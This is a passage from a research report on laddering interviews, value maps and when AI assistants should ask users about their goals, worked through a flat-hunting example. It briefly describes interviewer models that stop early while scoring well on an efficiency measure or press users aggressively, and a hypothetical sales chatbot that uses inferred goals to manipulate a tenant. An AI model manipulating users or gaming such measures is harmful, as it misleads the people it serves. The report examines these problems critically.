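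Ladderbot, the chatbot, probably produced far fewer ladders ending in a value than the forms did, as Rietz concludes. Rietz cites 739 links to values for the chatbot against 1,423 for the forms, but the groups were very different sizes, and the number of links per person was about the same. However, these counts include indirect links, so a value at the end of a ten-step ladder adds nine links, while one at the end of a four-step ladder adds three. Ladderbot's ladders were more than twice as long, so if they had ended in values as often, they should have produced many more links to values per person.

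Differences between coders could also explain this result. Two coders classified the answers from the forms, and a third classified those from Ladderbot. If the third coder was less likely to classify an answer as a value, Ladderbot would look worse at reaching values even if people had told it just as much.

Ladderbot also asked what could go wrong with a function, which the forms did not. About a quarter of the links from attributes in its interviews led to drawbacks, such as having to be available all the time or losing control of private information. A flat-hunter who is asked only why she wants to live near the office might never mention that she dreads meeting colleagues at the supermarket. Asking about drawbacks could reveal a goal that repeated "why" questions would miss, though it could also give her a worry she didn't have before.

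Hanschmann and colleagues later replaced the rules with a language model in LadderChat (2025), which interviewed people about smartwatches. *LadderTeam* (Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell, 2026) describes that work as preliminary support for using models as laddering interviewers.

### Interviews that end too soon

LadderTeam, the system that Aithal and colleagues built, uses two language models. One interviews a person about a draft screen of a software product, and the other, called the Judge, scores each question and answer in the background. The interview starts from a vague comment such as "something feels off". A human facilitator picks out the unclear phrase, and the interviewer offers four possible meanings for the person to choose from. Each turn then has five steps:

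1. A model labels the person's latest answer, for example as an attribute or a consequence.
2. Ordinary program code checks whether the chain is complete, going in circles or stuck.
3. The Judge scores the last question and can suggest a different tactic.
4. The interviewer writes the next question.
5. The person answers.

The system can follow any of three methods. In the first, it looks for an attribute, a consequence and a value. In the second, "five whys", it traces a problem back to its cause. In the third, "jobs to be done", it asks about the person's situation, what she wants to do, what result she hopes for and what is in the way.

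Aithal and colleagues tried the system on one human and seven simulated people, then ran 216 interviews with scripted answers. They used two scripts, one for a reluctant person and one for a terse person. Four models each used all three methods on three problems with a screen, running each combination three times with each script. If the interviewer asked a generic question, the script repeated an unhelpful answer. If the interviewer ignored something new, the script went back to an earlier, more dismissive answer. Only questions that built on the person's own words led to the final answer.

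The program counted 214 interviews (99.1%) as reaching a natural end, but the interviewer drew out the scripted final answer in only 175 (81.0%). At least 39 interviews therefore ended naturally by that measure without producing the final answer. Aithal and colleagues found that the interviewer had typically accepted a step in the middle of the chain as its end.

| Method | Final answer reached, reluctant script | Final answer reached, terse script |
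|---|---|---|
| Attribute, consequence, value | 34 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Five whys | 26 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Jobs to be done | 33 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

The method that relies most on plain "why" questions did worst. Bigger models didn't clearly do better. Gemma, a fairly small model that runs on local hardware, reached the final answer in 49 of its 54 interviews, compared with 46 for GPT-5.5, 42 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 38 for Qwen. The interviews covered only three problems, so the ranking could easily change with a fourth.

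One of the measures even rewarded stopping early. Aithal and colleagues defined efficiency as four divided by the average number of turns, with a maximum of 1. Using five whys on the terse script, GPT-5.5 stopped after four turns every time and scored 1 for efficiency, but it missed the final answer in three of nine interviews. When looking for a value on the same script, Gemma averaged 5.6 turns and scored 0.73, but it got the final answer all nine times. Reynolds and Phillips's proposal to judge interviews by their share of complete ladders has a similar weakness, because a ladder can have every level and still stop short of the person's real reason.

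The test doesn't penalise pressing too hard. The interviewee is a script, so it can't get annoyed or invent a noble reason to satisfy a persistent interviewer. Aithal and colleagues note that GPT-5.5 got some of its perfect results through aggressive, repetitive questioning. With a real flat-hunter, the same persistence might produce the made-up answers that sceptics of laddering worry about.

The results also aren't evidence about values in this report's sense, because LadderTeam defines a value as a concrete requirement that a software team can implement. In one example from the paper, a user complains that a table doesn't show the right data. The requirement is to add height, weight and body mass index, and the purpose behind it is to meet billing targets. LadderTeam counts the requirement as the value. A similar interview about flats could stop at "no more than fifteen minutes' walk from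 the office". That would make the search easier by describing the means more exactly, but the end would remain unstated.

### The quality of AI-led interviews

Geiecke and Jaravel (2025), in *Conversations at Scale*, tested AI interviewers on real people, on topics including how they had chosen their homes. Their system gives a single model, GPT-4o, a page of instructions based on advice from sociologists. The model should let people raise topics themselves, ask about specific events and never suggest an answer. The sample questions include "Why is this important to you?", but the model can ask others. This is closer to soft laddering than Ladderbot is, though the model isn't required to move from concrete attributes up to values.

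Sociology PhD students graded twenty of the transcripts against what a human expert could have achieved by text chat, with 3 for an average expert and 5 for the best. The average was 2.95, and no transcript got a 5. In a second exercise, Geiecke and Jaravel also had four people with or near a PhD conduct interviews, and graders who weren't told which transcript came from which kind of interview scored them all:

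| Interview | Grade against an expert using text chat | Grade against an expert face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Human, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Human, text chat | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| AI, text chat | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| AI, voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |

Each average comes from 15 to 17 grades and has a standard error of about 0.3, so most of these differences could be chance. Only the gap between the voice AI and the humans who had to type is clear for both kinds of expert. By these grades, the AI interviewers seem to have been about as good as competent human ones.

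But the graders judged the questions and answers, not whether the answers were true. An excellent interviewer could draw out a detailed but mistaken account of why someone chose a flat. A result that Geiecke and Jaravel report from Chopra and Haaland (2024) therefore matters more than the grades. Chopra and Haaland used AI-led interviews to ask people why they did or didn't own shares, and the answers predicted people's choices in a follow-up survey eight months later. However, those choices were still survey responses, and the result doesn't show that the links between reasons predicted anything beyond what the reasons alone did.

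People may also tell an AI interviewer things they wouldn't tell a human. Geiecke and Jaravel used an AI to interview 422 French voters a week before the 2024 election, and some said they preferred the AI because it didn't judge them. A tenant who wants her boss to see her at her desk at seven might admit that more readily to an AI.

In another of their studies, 466 Americans interviewed about what gives their lives meaning wrote more than twice as much as people did in ordinary text boxes. They mentioned pets, which a researcher writing a list of options could easily have left out, about as often as religion. Open interviews with large samples can therefore find unexpected reasons that small studies tend to drop at the cut-off.

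The questions may not have to be clever. *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models* (2023), by Cuevas and colleagues, sets out ways to measure how rich a chatbot's interviews are. According to Geiecke and Jaravel's summary of the results, people were more satisfied with a language model than with a program that always asked the same follow-up questions, but their answers were no richer on various measures. Geiecke and Jaravel contrast this with the high marks their own interviews received. If Cuevas and colleagues are right, a fixed list of "why" questions might do nearly as well for building a map.

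### Values that models find too often

Coding 3,000 interviews would take a human team months. Geiecke and Jaravel had a model read one transcript at a time, label whether it mentioned a given source of meaning, and justify the label in one sentence. The model's labels correlated with human coders' labels 84% as strongly as human coders' labels correlated with each other. Asking for the justification made the model's labels more like the human ones.

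Inferring the values behind what people say is harder than noticing what they mention. Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, tested four openly available models on twelve two-hour interviews with people in China about their hopes, worries and families. The models had to name each person's three most prominent values from Schwartz's ten types. Six experts independently did the same, and the study used their majority view as the answer key.

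The experts didn't agree very well. Each matched the majority of the others on about 58% of the values. The best model, Qwen, managed 57%, while Llama and Mistral were a little above 50%. A small DeepSeek model scored 25%, below the 30% expected from random picks. Qwen was much worse than the experts at putting the three values in the right order, which an assistant would need to know to choose between two flats.

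All four models named Security far more often than the experts did. Kostina and colleagues suggest that the experts may have overlooked something, or that the models may have picked up biases in training. The subject of the interviews could also have contributed, because the interviewers asked people about their families and anxieties, and the safety of one's family counts as security in Schwartz's scheme.

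Suppose a model with this bias codes the twenty people who wanted to be near the office, and labels two of the six "family" ladders and two of the six "health" ladders as "financial security". Security would go from four people to eight and become the most common reason on the map. Interviewing 2,000 such people wouldn't help, because a consistent bias doesn't average out the way random mistakes do, so the margin of error would shrink around the wrong number. A cut-off would make the error worse, since it removes the links the model has weakened and keeps the ones it has inflated.

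Kostina and colleagues also tested whether the models' uncertainty fell on the same values as the experts'. They varied the wording of the instructions and measured how much each model's answers changed. Llama's and Qwen's answers varied less across wordings than the experts' answers varied from one expert to another. The highest correlation between a model's uncertainty and the experts' was only 0.46, for Qwen. A model's consistent answers therefore don't show that the interview was clear. Combining three models by majority vote raised agreement with the experts by nearly ten points over the average single model, but it can't remove a bias that all three share.

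None of this tests whether models can code links, because the experts and the models named only values. A value map also needs the consequences that led to those values.

### Reasons without respondents

Online shops have millions of purchase records but hardly any interviews, so some researchers use a language model to generate possible reasons for the purchases. FolkScope (2023) starts with pairs of products that the same Amazon customers bought. A model writes possible reasons for buying both, and human raters judge whether a sample of these reasons is plausible. The researchers use the ratings to train a filter for the rest. Amazon's COSMO (2024) applies a similar method to purchases that follow a search. The result is a graph that links products to reasons on a much larger scale than a laddering study could.

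But nobody asked the customers for their reasons. A reason gets into such a graph because a model writes it and the raters find it believable. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments suggest that this is a poor test, because a believable reason can easily be wrong. For flats near an office, the graph would probably include family, health and money, but it could not show how many tenants have each reason unless the designers added evidence from the tenants.

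*Behavior2Value* (2026) infers values directly from behaviour. The task is to read one episode of someone's online shopping and identify, from a purpose-made list, the values it reflects. Its model, B2V-Verifier, is trained to check whether the behaviour provides enough evidence for each value. This safeguard is useful because saving five flats near her office is good evidence that a tenant wants a short commute, but almost no evidence that she has children. However, going straight from behaviour to values leaves out the consequences in between, which would often be the most useful part for choosing a flat.

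### Hierarchies that aren't about means and ends

Other researchers have built hierarchies of values from text that people wrote for their own purposes. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, selected 5,728 dilemmas from an existing dataset, all posted on four Reddit advice forums. One dilemma was whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option in one to four words, in this case "fulfillment" and "stability". This produced 2,288 different values. Two of the researchers checked 800 of these labels, and both accepted 92%.

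To arrange the values into a hierarchy, Chen and colleagues turned each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning, grouped values with similar numbers, and had GPT-4o name each group. Repeating this produced 175 groups, then 33, and finally four: exploration and growth, security and stability, achievement and impact, and benevolence and connection. The researchers, not the method, chose the number four. In a check on 458 of the original values, two people agreed on the top-level group for 92% of them, and the hierarchy's placement matched theirs for 97% of those.

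The check shows that the grouping is sensible, but not that anyone pursues a lower value for the sake of a higher one, because a line in this hierarchy means "is a kind of". For example, the mother from earlier does an evening course so that she can provide for her children. The hierarchy would presumably file her course under growth, but an assistant needs to know that she does it for her family. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) builds its hierarchy from existing theories instead of forum posts, but its levels also run from abstract principles down to concrete instances of them.

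Chen and colleagues recorded conflicts between values, which a means-end map leaves out. In the career forum, security often clashed with growth. In the forums for friendship and for men's and women's questions, security clashed more with respect, connection and commitment. An assistant could use such patterns to decide which trade-off to raise with a user.

They then had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between the two options in each dilemma. Across all the forums, the models favored growth over benevolence and connection. The test didn't measure how well the models could infer what the writer wanted. Still, an assistant with the same leaning might fill a gap in a user's map with study when she wants to see her children. This bias would be hard to correct for, because models lean in different directions on different tasks. Kostina and colleagues' models overused security,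 and the digital twins in Peng and colleagues' studies preferred whatever sounded respectable.

In the moral graph of Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), the links instead represent what people see as gains in wisdom. A chatbot interviews people about how they would handle a difficult situation and writes a "values card" for each person, describing what they would pay attention to when choosing. Other participants then read about someone who has moved from one value to another in that situation, and say whether the person has become wiser. If enough say yes, the graph gets an arrow from the first value to the second. The trial involved 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions, including one about abortion.

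| Structure | What a line from A to B means | An example for flat-hunting |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical value map | People want A for the sake of B | Short commute → more time at home |
| Purchase-reason graph | B is a plausible reason for choosing A | Flat near the office → save on fares |
| Hierarchy of similar values | A is a kind of B | Seeing the children → connection |
| Moral graph | People judge B wiser than A in this situation | Impressing the boss → being there for the children |

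An assistant that mistook the lines in a moral graph for means-end links would conclude that a user who wants to impress her boss is doing it for her children, when the graph only records that other people think she should put her children first. A moral graph may be a good way to decide what advice to give, but it isn't evidence of what a particular person wants, and Klingefjord and colleagues didn't design it to be.

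### With and without a map

No published experiment appears to have compared an assistant that has an explicit map of people's goals with the same assistant without the map. COSMO probably comes closest. Its developers found that a model was better at judging whether a product suited a search when it also had the generated reasons. But that task doesn't require knowing which of several reasons a customer has, and a graph of purchase reasons doesn't map anyone's ladders.

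The experiment wouldn't be difficult to set up. Flat-hunters would make a short request, and one of four versions of the assistant would recommend a flat:

- One version has only the request.
- One also has a plain list of the attributes, consequences and values that other tenants mentioned.
- One has the same items with their links, as a map.
- One has the map with its links shuffled at random.

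If the real map did no better than the list, the links would add nothing. If the shuffled map did as well as the real one, the benefit would come from prompting the model to consider people's reasons, not from the interview findings. The flats would also have to differ so that different likely reasons favour different flats.

The study would need to be fairly large. If the assistant chose the right flat for 50% of users without a map and 60% with one, each group would need about 390 users to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ladderbot's trial completed 256 interviews in a week, so finding 1,560 people is feasible. Establishing which flat was right for each of them would be harder, and the best judge would probably be the tenant, after living there for a few months.

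## When an assistant should ask instead of acting on an inferred goal

All four versions of the assistant in that experiment would recommend a flat without speaking to the tenant first. A real assistant could ask her why she wants to live near the office. Answering would take her a few seconds and might save her from a year in the wrong flat. Whether the assistant should ask depends on how good its guess is, how much a mistake would harm her and how much she minds the question.

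### The value of a question

Suppose the assistant's guess about the user's goal is right with probability *p*. A flat that serves her real goal is worth *g* points to her, a flat chosen for the wrong goal costs her *l*, and a question costs her *c* in time and patience. If her answer always reveals the goal, then:

- acting on the guess is worth pg − (1 − p)l
- asking first is worth g − c

So asking is better when:

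c < (1 − p)(g + l)

The right-hand side is the chance of a wrong guess multiplied by the difference in value between a right flat and a wrong one. For the invented flat-hunters who wanted to be near the office, the best guess was right 30% of the time. With g = 10 and l = 5, acting on that guess has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5, which is worse than doing nothing. Asking is better than acting if the annoyance of a question is less than 0.7 × 15 = 10.5, so acting would be better only if the question annoyed her more than a right flat would please her.

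The assistant can also take the request literally and find a flat near the office. A short commute helps with most of the likely reasons, so suppose this is worth 6 points on average. Asking now has to beat 6 instead of −0.5:

| What the user has said | Chance that the best guess is right | Act on the guess | Take it literally | Ask if a question costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the office | 30% | −0.5 | 6 | 4 |
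| Near the office, for more time at home | 60% | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| With a home office | 90% | 8.5 | 6 | 1.5 |

With these numbers, a guess has to be right more than 73% of the time to beat a literal search, and only the last one is. A map could therefore help an assistant even when it can't identify the user's goal, by showing which requests leave the goal open. (The 90% comes from only ten people, so it is a shaky basis for skipping the question.)

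Whether the assistant should ask depends on how much a wrong guess would lose as well as how likely it is. If the assistant paid a non-refundable deposit, so that a wrong guess lost 50 points, even the 90% guess would be worth only 4 points, less than the literal search. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) predicts that people ask clarifying questions on the same principle, and that uncertainty matters most when mistakes have serious consequences. It combines the two factors in expected regret, which is how much someone expects to lose by acting now instead of with full information. For the flat-hunter, the expected regret of acting on the guess is (1 − p)(g + l).

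The formula assumes that she knows her reason and gives it. If she makes one up one time in five, as sceptics of laddering would expect, asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 − c, or 7 − c, which beats the literal search only if c is less than one point. A question about two real flats may work better, because people seem to know which features matter to them better than they know why.

### Experiments with assistants that ask

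Someone who enjoys articles about tennis might follow the professional game or want to improve her own serve. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to explain why a model might need to ask. The study's 388 participants had five minutes to convey their preferences, for example by answering GPT-4's questions or by writing a paragraph. GPT-4 then predicted which articles they would read, when they would accept stealing a loaf of bread, or which e-mail addresses they thought a program should allow.

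The model's questions outperformed participants' paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, or seven when speed also counted. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs on all three subjects, though the difference was not always significant. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing, and often less. A paragraph could also misstate what its writer wanted. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

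GPT-4 was only told to ask informative questions. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to ask better ones. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed some of the details, and had the model question a simulated user who knew the full description. The model's reward was the share of missing details it recovered. With the same number of questions, training raised this share from 28% to 78%. Training made almost no difference when the model couldn't ask anything, so the improvement came from asking better questions rather than from guessing better.

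The researchers then tested it on 76 people, who each tried to get an image generator to reproduce a photograph. They could stop answering whenever they liked:

| Average per picture | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

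The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how much effort they demand from the user. People answered fewer questions with the trained model, but each exchange was more than twice as long. The shorter total time suggests that the trained model did reduce effort, although Pranav M R and colleagues didn't measure mental effort. Their participants could also look at the photograph throughout, whereas someone searching for a flat has nothing similar to consult when an assistant asks what she wants.

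The trained models were worse at deciding when to stop asking questions. When they could choose how many to ask simulated users, they recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer details than when they had to ask one question per missing detail.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model do a version of the calculation above before each question. The model assigns probabilities to the user's possible goals, estimates how each possible answer would change its choice, and asks only if the expected improvement exceeds a set penalty per question. The method matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, in tasks that included booking flights and shopping online.

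It did less well when the penalty for asking questions was high. At the highest penalty in a guessing game, it scored −0.96, while an assistant that asked nothing scored 0. The calculation also depends on the model's probabilities, which were less reliable for diagnosing diseases than for guessing animals. For flat-hunting, interviews with real tenants could supply better probabilities.

#### Acting first and accepting corrections

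An assistant may not need to ask first if the user can easily correct it. Suppose it shows the flat-hunter a flat chosen for family life, and she explains what is wrong if the guess was mistaken. She has to do this only 70% of the time, so acting first is less trouble for her on average if a correction is less than about 1.4 times as much trouble as a question (1 ÷ 0.7). That is plausible when the assistant is only suggesting a flat, but not when it has signed the lease. She also has to notice the mistake. A flat across the road from the office might look fine to someone who wanted a daily walk and hadn't thought about the distance.

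*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that compares asking with acting and being corrected. In a question-answering test, it was the only method that needed less total help when users could correct it. In another test, it prepared meals for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% of the preferences of users it had no information about, compared with about 44% for a model trained to ask, while asking about a fifth as many questions.

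Some of that success came from examples of other users' preferences, without which the system satisfied only 49.5%. This is encouraging for using interviews with other tenants, although the examples were lists of preferences with no means-end links. Simulated users may also resemble one another more than real people do.

More reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model ask more questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at any reasoning setting above low. They think models use the extra reasoning to improve their answer instead of considering whether they need to know more. Someone looking for a flat might then get a well-researched list based on a wrong guess about why they want one.

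#### Asking in everyday use

Data from real use is more reassuring. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), its programming assistant Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of the times it stops work, 35% are to offer a choice between approaches and 13% are to clarify a vague request. Users most often interrupt it to correct it or supply missing technical information. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The figures also don't measure how often it asks what a program is for, the closest equivalent to asking why someone wants a flat.

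The burden a question places on the user also depends on what else they are doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers a setting in which several tasks compete for one person's attention and an assistant can keep working while it waits for an answer. A flat-hunting assistant could start searching near the office before the user replies. But it should be wary of turning one question into a full laddering interview. In *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys*, Jacobsen, Cox and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that ask follow-up questions, including "why" questions, and note, citing earlier research, that such probing can make an interview less pleasant.

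### Anthropic's guidance on unstated goals

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, which includes interpreting requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks Claude to improve an essay's flow probably doesn't want it to change the argument.

The document separates a user's immediate desires from her final goals, meaning the motivations behind the request. The flat-hunter's immediate desire might be a flat near the office, and her final goal might be more time with her family. The document also lists "background desiderata", which are standards, such as hot water, that she might not mention even if asked about her goals. A means-end map would probably leave these out, because tenants in an interview would also take them for granted.

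Under the constitution, Claude should point out other bugs it notices while fixing one, but not necessarily fix them. An assistant could likewise mention a weak guess about a goal without acting on it. It could search for flats near the office, as the user asked, and add that if she wants to save money, flats on the bus route are cheaper even with the fares. She still gets the search she asked for, and she can correct the guess in one short reply.

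Askell and colleagues also tell Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Claude can say it disagrees with how a user wants something done, but should then do it her way. So even if an assistant is nearly certain that she wants more time with her children, it shouldn't search in a different area without telling her because the schools are better there.

Claude's constitution asks it to look for "the most plausible interpretation" of what people want. Following this instruction alone could cause trouble, because the most plausible goal can still be improbable, as "family" is for a user who wants to be near the office. The constitution also asks Claude to balance the instruction against the user's other interests, and Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. Neither document gives a probability at which a guess is good enough to act on.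 A single threshold wouldn't work, since an assistant needs much less confidence to suggest a flat than to sign a lease.

### Persuasion and privacy

Marketers have used means-end maps largely to design advertising, and an assistant can use the same map to sell to someone as well as to help her. If a letting agent's chatbot knew that a tenant wanted more time with her children, it could promote a damp flat by telling her she would get home before their bedtime.

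A persuader can also use worse guesses than an assistant can. In the ask-or-act calculation, the user's loss from a wrong flat is a reason to ask first. A seller may lose almost nothing when a pitch fails, so he can try the most likely goal without asking. Among 1,000 tenants who want to be near the office, a pitch about family would match the goals of about 300, compared with 250 for a goal picked at random from the four. If matching pitches sell better, the 50 extra matches help the seller, even though the guess is far too poor for an assistant acting on the tenant's behalf.

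Questions could influence people too, for example by making family seem like the proper reason to move. Li and colleagues looked for this effect and found none. People who had talked to GPT-4 answered "yes" to about the same proportion of test questions as people who had written a paragraph. But this comparison would miss changes in opposite directions that cancelled out, and GPT-4's task was to learn people's preferences rather than change them.

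Keeping goals from an assistant also has risks. Pranav M R and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which language models chose between products with matching prices and ratings. Nudges easily swayed many of the models, but an explicit user profile suppressed the effect. An assistant that doesn't know what a tenant wants may therefore be easier for a letting agent to influence.

Inferring goals raises a privacy problem because an assistant can work out things the user never chose to tell it. Li and colleagues point to research showing that a little information about someone can sometimes predict much more. Suppose a woman who lives with her partner asks for a small flat near her office, available this week, and wants no letters sent to her current address. An assistant might infer that she is leaving him. If it stores that guess and later mentions it on a device she shares with her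 partner, it could put her in danger, and even a wrong guess could do harm.

Berisha and Konečnik Ruzzier (2026), in *Applying Means–End Chain Theory to Online Buying*, used laddering to ask ten online shoppers why they disclose personal data, and found both practical and emotional motives. Those shoppers could decide whether a benefit was worth sharing an e-mail address, but they couldn't make that decision about a value that a shop had inferred without telling them. A shop could also misuse the study's map of motives to get people to disclose more data.

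Dong and colleagues say that users should be able to decline a question, and that assistants should collect no more sensitive information than they need. For flat-hunting, this often means that the assistant should stop asking well below the top of the ladder. It needs to know that the woman wants to move this week and receive no post at home, but it can find her a flat without asking why.
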